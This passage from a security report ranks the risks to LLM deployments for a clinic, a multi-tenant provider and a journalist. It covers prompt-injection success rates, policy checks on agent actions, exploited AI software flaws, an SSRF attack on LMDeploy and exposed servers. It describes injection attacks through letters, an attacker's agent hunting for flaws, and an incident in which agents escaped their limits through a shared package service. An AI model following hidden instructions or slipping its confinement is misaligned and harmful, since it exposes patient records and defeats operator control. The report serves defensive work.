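Besides endorsement, operators can allow exceptions through declassification, which permits the release of particular secret information. Someone has to authorise each exception, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests grow tired and approve them without thinking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that takes labels into account and, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, reduces the number of requests. At the clinic, a doctor could approve an e-mail after seeing its recipient and text, but would learn little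 from a request to approve "untrusted data".

### Whether a robust model would be enough

If models rarely followed hidden instructions, the clinic might prefer to avoid these costs. Model developers made progress in 2026. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker of model safety on December 1. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the lowest chances of a prompt injection attack succeeding within 15 attempts were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

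In earlier figures, the risk also grows with repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If each set of 15 attempts had the 2.3% chance of success listed on the December tracker, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about 27% of the time. This estimate is rough because attempts are not really independent. VentureBeat reported that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

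A model can also resist the attacks it was trained against much better than other attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that had succeeded in 84% of new scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which place the malicious text in the user's own message. In the test that Schneier on Security reported, which hid instructions in outside content, attackers succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The two tests measure different attacks, and the clinic's letters are closer to the second.

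The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when extra software scanned incoming text and blocked dangerous actions. Without that software, the attack success rate was 3.7%. If the 129 tests were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

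The clinic cannot run any of these models on its own server because their developers do not release the weights. Models it could download did much worse on the December tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With such a model, the clinic would have to assume that someone will eventually take control of the assistant through a letter.

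*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that a model should not be the only barrier, because it can misinterpret a request and a small change in the input can change its behaviour. For an assistant that only suggests recipes, a 2% risk of a successful attack after 15 attempts may be acceptable, and the burden of a policy system that checks its actions may outweigh the benefit. For an assistant that can send patient records to strangers, the check is justified. Robust models remain useful alongside it because they can resist an instruction to write a misleading summary, which no check on actions would catch.

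### Rules that ordinary language leaves vague

Another objection is that nobody can write a complete policy. A doctor may say "don't share anything sensitive", but a program cannot enforce that rule until someone defines "sensitive". A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project and then to summarise it. The first request requires permission to write in one comment box, and the second only permission to read. By the time of the second request, the agent may already have read untrusted text, which could influence any new policy that a model derives from the conversation.

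*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* largely accepts this difficulty. Researchers have built reliable systems that enforce a formal policy, and others that use a model to translate ordinary language into one. The translation is not guaranteed to be correct, and checking it against the original would require interpreting ordinary language, which is itself uncertain. The paper proposes narrowing the problem by fixing the meaning of terms such as "trusted site" in advance and limiting the forms a policy can take.

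A policy can be useful even if it covers only part of what people want. The clinic can state exactly which patient's records a request may access, which addresses may receive e-mail and which tools may run after the assistant reads outside text. Its administrators could write these rules by hand because the assistant has few tasks, but they could not do so for a general agent that books travel one day and edits software the next.

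The rules also need to apply to actions whose meaning is clear. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and a click alone reveals little about what the agent is doing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, because a message that posts a comment has the same meaning whichever button produced it.

### Whether capable agents will escape their limits

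A more pessimistic objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The main evidence is the July 2026 incident, in which the package service that OpenAI's agents used was itself a confused deputy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the principles failed in identifiable ways, since nobody checked the service's requests on the agents' behalf, and supposedly separate agents could write to the same storage. On this view, the remedy is to apply the principles to shared services and indirect routes as well.

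That reply is only partly convincing, because someone can describe almost any escape afterwards as a failure to apply a principle properly. It shows how to repair the design, but not that a designer would have found every escape route beforehand. The paper acknowledges that complete mediation is hard to build around large, general-purpose services. An operator can make this easier by giving an agent access to fewer services.

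The objection also counts against relying on the model, since an agent that can defeat an external check can probably defeat its own training too. Explicit rules at least let people see why the system allowed an action and examine the rule without waiting for an attack. Removing a permission, such as the clinic assistant's ability to send e-mail, also leaves earlier restrictions in place, provided that the enforcement works. Retraining a model against one attack does not guarantee that it will still resist others.

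## Which flaws to examine first

The clinic has more components than its staff can check at once. They can decide what to check first by asking who can reach each component, what it can access, and how much effort and luck an attack on it needs. A component generally moves down the list if few people can reach it, if it can access little, or if an attack needs a lot of effort or luck. For example, a flaw that would expose every patient record can wait if nobody outside the server room can reach it.

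If the clinic's gateway were LiteLLM, it should be examined before the risk of Rowhammer attacks. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, some versions checked a caller's API key by pasting it into the text of a database query. A stranger could therefore send database commands in place of a key and read the credentials stored in the gateway. GPUThor, the strongest of the Rowhammer attacks, can give an attacker control of a whole machine, but on a well-configured one it takes days and requires access to the same graphics card.

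A severity score can't replace these questions, because it describes a flaw without regard to where the software runs. The flaw in vLLM's video decoder scored 9.8 but did not affect the clinic, whose model handles only text.

### What attackers have exploited

CISA's public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have used and sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix them. At least seven of its 2026 entries concern software built for AI.

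| Added in 2026 | Software | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Langflow | Strangers could run code (CVE-2026-33017) |
| May 8 | LiteLLM gateway | Strangers could read stored credentials (CVE-2026-42208) |
| June | LiteLLM gateway | Any user could run commands (CVE-2026-42271) |
| July 7 | Langflow | Any user could run another user's workflow (CVE-2026-55255) |
| August 5 | Langflow | Strangers could run code on default installations (CVE-2026-9198) |
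| September 2 | LiteLLM gateway | Strangers could reach connected tools with a made-up token (CVE-2026-59822) |
| November 23 | MONAI Label, which helps people annotate medical images | Path traversal, meaning access to files outside the intended folder (CVE-2026-133968) |

Attackers could exploit four of these flaws without logging in, and two more with only an ordinary account. The March, July and August entries come from Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), the same outlet's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) and The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). The last entry comes from 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

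AI software is still a small part of the catalogue. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* counted 324 additions in 2026 up to November 27, so the seven make up about 2%. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* makes a similar point about news coverage of AI tools.

The attackers mostly chose software that stores credentials for other systems. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes break-ins to LiteLLM, Kestra (which automates workflows) and RAGFlow (which answers questions from documents) that Microsoft documented in August. The intruders stole credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. On September 2, CISA also listed a flaw in Starlette, a general web framework. vLLM's API server is built on software that uses Starlette, so the clinic should check which version of Starlette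 it has.

CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, but a listing can come late. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw attackers using the March Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its advisory, but CISA didn't list it until eight days after the advisory. The July entry came 12 days after Sysdig first saw an attack. The catalogue also covers only numbered flaws, and a database left without a password, like DeepSeek's, doesn't get a number.

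Attacks are also taking less effort. The Hacker News reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used a DeepSeek model as an agent to look for targets. When restrictive settings on one system blocked its attack on Langflow, the agent researched other flaws, including some in the automation tool n8n, so the failure set the attacker back little.

### An inference server attacked in half a day

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is an inference server for text models and for models that accept images. A user can give the server an image's web address, and the server fetches the image. Before version 0.12.3, it did not check where the address led, which left it open to the same kind of server-side request forgery (SSRF) as LiteLLM.

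GitHub published the flaw on its main advisory page on April 21, 2026, and Sysdig soon put a vulnerable copy online as a decoy. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory named the faulty file and the missing check.

Someone using a single IP address sent ten requests in eight minutes. They first tried to collect cloud credentials from an internal service that gives a rented Amazon machine temporary keys to the customer's account. They also looked for Redis and MySQL databases on the same machine, tested whether the server could contact an outside site, and tried a management function that can cut the links between parts of a cluster.

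The incident involved one attacker and one decoy, so it doesn't show how many real servers were attacked. The warning time may also have been longer than 12 hours, because LMDeploy's own project page had carried the advisory since April 18. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks, suggests that language models help attackers turn advisories into exploits, but offers no evidence that this attacker used a language model.

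Even three and a half days is too short for an organisation that installs updates once a month, so it needs some protection that works before the update is installed. Amazon lets customers require a session token for its credential service, and an attacker could not obtain one through the LMDeploy flaw. Limiting the server's outgoing connections would also have blocked contact with the outside site.

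### How many servers strangers can reach

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted how many services running such software are open to the internet. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the default ports, page titles and other signs of 15 programs. By April 20, 2025, they had found 320,102 services, including 155,423 running Ollama and 6,077 running vLLM.

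They then sent requests without a login to a sample of each program's services, using 158 functions from the programs' documentation. They chose sample sizes to give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The share of services that answered was 80.5% for Ollama, 10.2% for llama.cpp, 2.8% for vLLM and 0.5% for Open WebUI, a chat interface.

Hou and colleagues give no overall share, but weighting each program's rate by its number of services suggests that about 43% of services, or some 133,000, answered requests from strangers. Ollama accounts for 94% of those 133,000, so the estimate mainly reflects Ollama. It excludes two of the 15 programs because their functions vary too much to test.

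Some services that answered revealed little more than a version number, so not every answer is a serious exposure. But over 70% of the sampled Ollama services listed their models, 57% responded to requests to generate text, and 28% responded to the function that deletes a model. More than 40% of all the services used plain HTTP, which leaves prompts unencrypted on the network.

The total of 320,102 probably overcounts separate language model servers. One domain accounted for 6,206 services on two network addresses. Another 29,057 were Jupyter notebooks or FastAPI pages, which are general programming tools and may be unrelated to language models. The low rate for vLLM is also hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues say that low rates may mean stricter protection or that only a web page was exposed.

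### Attacks known only from laboratories

No public report describes anyone timing a shared cache to spy on a real user. Sims found no known criminal use of GPU Rowhammer, and iTnews reported no sign that anyone had used the Whisper Leak attack on encrypted traffic.

The lack of reports is more informative for Rowhammer than for cache timing or eavesdropping, because hammering causes errors that an operator can notice, while victims of the other two would rarely have anything to report. Ordinary criminals probably don't use these attacks, because a stolen gateway key is easier to get and worth more. We don't know whether any government uses them, and intelligence agencies have no reason to publish their methods.

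### The order for the clinic

| Order | What to examine | Who can reach it | What an attacker gains | Effort and luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposed interfaces and credentials | Anyone on the internet, if a port is open | Conversations and keys | Often one request |
| 2 | File loading | Whoever published the model | Control of the GPU server | Works on loading, but the clinic has to choose the file |
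| 3 | Execution environment and outgoing connections | Anyone whose letter the assistant reads | Whatever the Python tool can read or contact | The model has to follow hidden text |
| 4 | Agent permissions | Anyone whose letter the assistant reads | Records the assistant can search | The model has to follow hidden text, and the data needs a way out |
| 5 | Tenant isolation | Staff, and other customers on the same GPU | One doctor's question, or in the worst case the server | Knowledge of the prompt's wording, or days of hammering |
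| 6 | Traffic metadata | Someone on the network path | The probable topic | A trained classifier and tolerance for false alarms |

The clinic can begin by scanning its public addresses from outside its network and comparing the open ports with the ones it meant to open. Then someone should log in as an ordinary doctor and try the administrators' functions. Both checks take little effort, and Zenity Labs' decoy gateways showed that strangers already make similar ones. Staff should also check software other than the assistant. MONAI Label, for example, is in CISA's catalogue, but a clinic that annotates scans with it may not have counted it as part of an AI system.

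File loading could do as much damage as an open port, because code in a malicious file runs with the server's permissions. File loading comes second because the clinic rarely installs new models and chooses their publishers. Refusing pickle files and checking the version of Transformers removes the flaws that researchers have demonstrated most often.

A letter containing hidden instructions could exploit both the Python tool and the assistant's permissions, and the attack may succeed easily because models the clinic can download resist such instructions poorly. The Python tool comes first because it can run any program, while the assistant's other tools can only search. Blocking the tool's outgoing connections also closes the easiest way for the assistant to send records out. If the clinic lets the assistant send e-mail, agent permissions should move up to second place, since a letter's instructions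 could then make the assistant both find a record and send it out.

This is the order for examining components, but quick fixes can be made out of order. Giving each doctor a separate cache salt takes one setting in the gateway, so the clinic can do it on the first day even though tenant isolation comes fifth.

### A large provider with many tenants

When a company sells access to a model, anyone with a payment card can open an account and try to cross the boundary between tenants. Tenant isolation therefore moves up to second in the order of examination, after exposed interfaces and credentials.

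The priority of the July Langflow flaw depends on how Langflow is hosted. The flaw let a user run someone else's stored workflow by giving its identifier, because the software never checked who owned it. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig found this adds nothing on a single organisation's own server, where Langflow's code execution flaw already gives an attacker everything. If a hosted service runs each customer's code in a separate sandbox, code execution alone leaves attackers inside their own sandbox, but the missing ownership check lets them run a victim's workflow with the victim's keys.

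Sysdig watched one attacker use both flaws against the same installation. The attacker spent most of their effort on code execution and sent only two requests through the ownership flaw. Those requests told the hijacked workflows to "leak api keys".

Execution environments would come third for the provider, because customers submit code as part of the service and a sandbox escape could reach many of them. File loading matters as much if customers can upload their own models, and much less if they can't. The provider also has to examine whether one customer can slow the rest, as a single client did in the GRIEF tests of vLLM. Traffic metadata moves above agent permissions, because padding replies protects every customer, while customers usually decide what their own agents may do.

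### A journalist under surveillance

Now suppose a journalist uses a hosted chatbot, and a government agency can watch the journalist's internet connection. The agency is already on the network path, so traffic metadata moves from last place to near the top. The metadata is also more valuable, because learning that a reporter has asked about a particular ministry's contracts could reveal a story before publication.

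False alarms are also much less of a problem for the agency than for someone watching a whole country, because it watches only one person who is likely to ask about the topic.

Conversations stored by the provider rank even higher if the agency can legally force the provider to hand them over, because the agency then gets the full text without guessing. Otherwise, traffic metadata ranks first. The journalist can't fix either problem, but can choose a service in another jurisdiction that pads its replies, and avoid applications that pass on replies one token at a time.

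Weak tenant isolation comes next. If a service shares its cache between accounts, an agency with a copy of a leaked document could test whether someone had recently pasted it into that service, as long as the agency could guess any text before it in the prompt.

File loading and execution environments are the lowest priority as long as the provider runs the model. Running a model on a laptop would remove the provider and the network traffic, but the journalist would then have to check whether a web page could reach the local server, as one could with Ollama.

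### OWASP's rival ordering

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3. Prompt injection is first, as in the previous edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest in order: sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (use of the model without limits on load or cost), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

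Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail, according to ReversingLabs. Practitioners still ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

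OWASP attributes the gap to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases and "the public count understates the risk". The security advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied give some support for an undercount, since they could record an injection as only a missing check. But OWASP's explanation is hard to test, because the same argument could defend a high rank for any risk that people spend money on.

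The incident data are also biased, since vulnerability databases contain many software flaws but seldom record manipulated answers. Neither the vote nor the count measures how likely a particular organisation is to be attacked.

Prompt injection is also a way of reaching a system, and the damage depends on what the model can do. Under the three questions, it would rank at or near the top for an agent that reads strangers' e-mail and can send its own, in agreement with OWASP. At the clinic, it accounts for the third and fourth places. OWASP's main advice, which fits both cases, is to assume that hidden instructions will eventually get through and to limit what the model can reach.

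The list is a poor guide on its own. None of its ten entries covers servers that lack a login, and unpatched gateways fit only loosely under supply chain risks, yet attackers used weaknesses of this kind in 2026. The list also seems to rank improper output handling too low by placing it last. Among the flaws that Ma and colleagues found to depend on the model, the most common was running the model's output.

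### What researchers study

Published research also concentrates on the model. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concerned behavioural integrity, meaning whether a model follows the rules it should. Only 13.3% concerned service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. Service integrity means that the provider runs the model the customer is paying for and bills for it correctly.

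The share of studies on model behaviour across the whole field is probably higher than 44.2%. Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies of behaviour because there were so many, but tried to find every study of the other goals. They also warn that their coverage of recent work is less complete and that their counts for less-studied areas, such as availability, are minimums.

The imbalance does not mean that researchers have chosen badly. Security engineers already know how to fix a missing login, so that problem needs few new papers, while nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore hidden instructions. The study also excluded general cloud security, which leaves out most research on open ports and stolen keys. But an operator who set priorities by the number of papers would start in the wrong place.

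The shortage of research matters more for availability, where operators have few studies to consult and even valid requests can stop a server. Researchers also tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks there, so operators choosing a defence often have only laboratory results.
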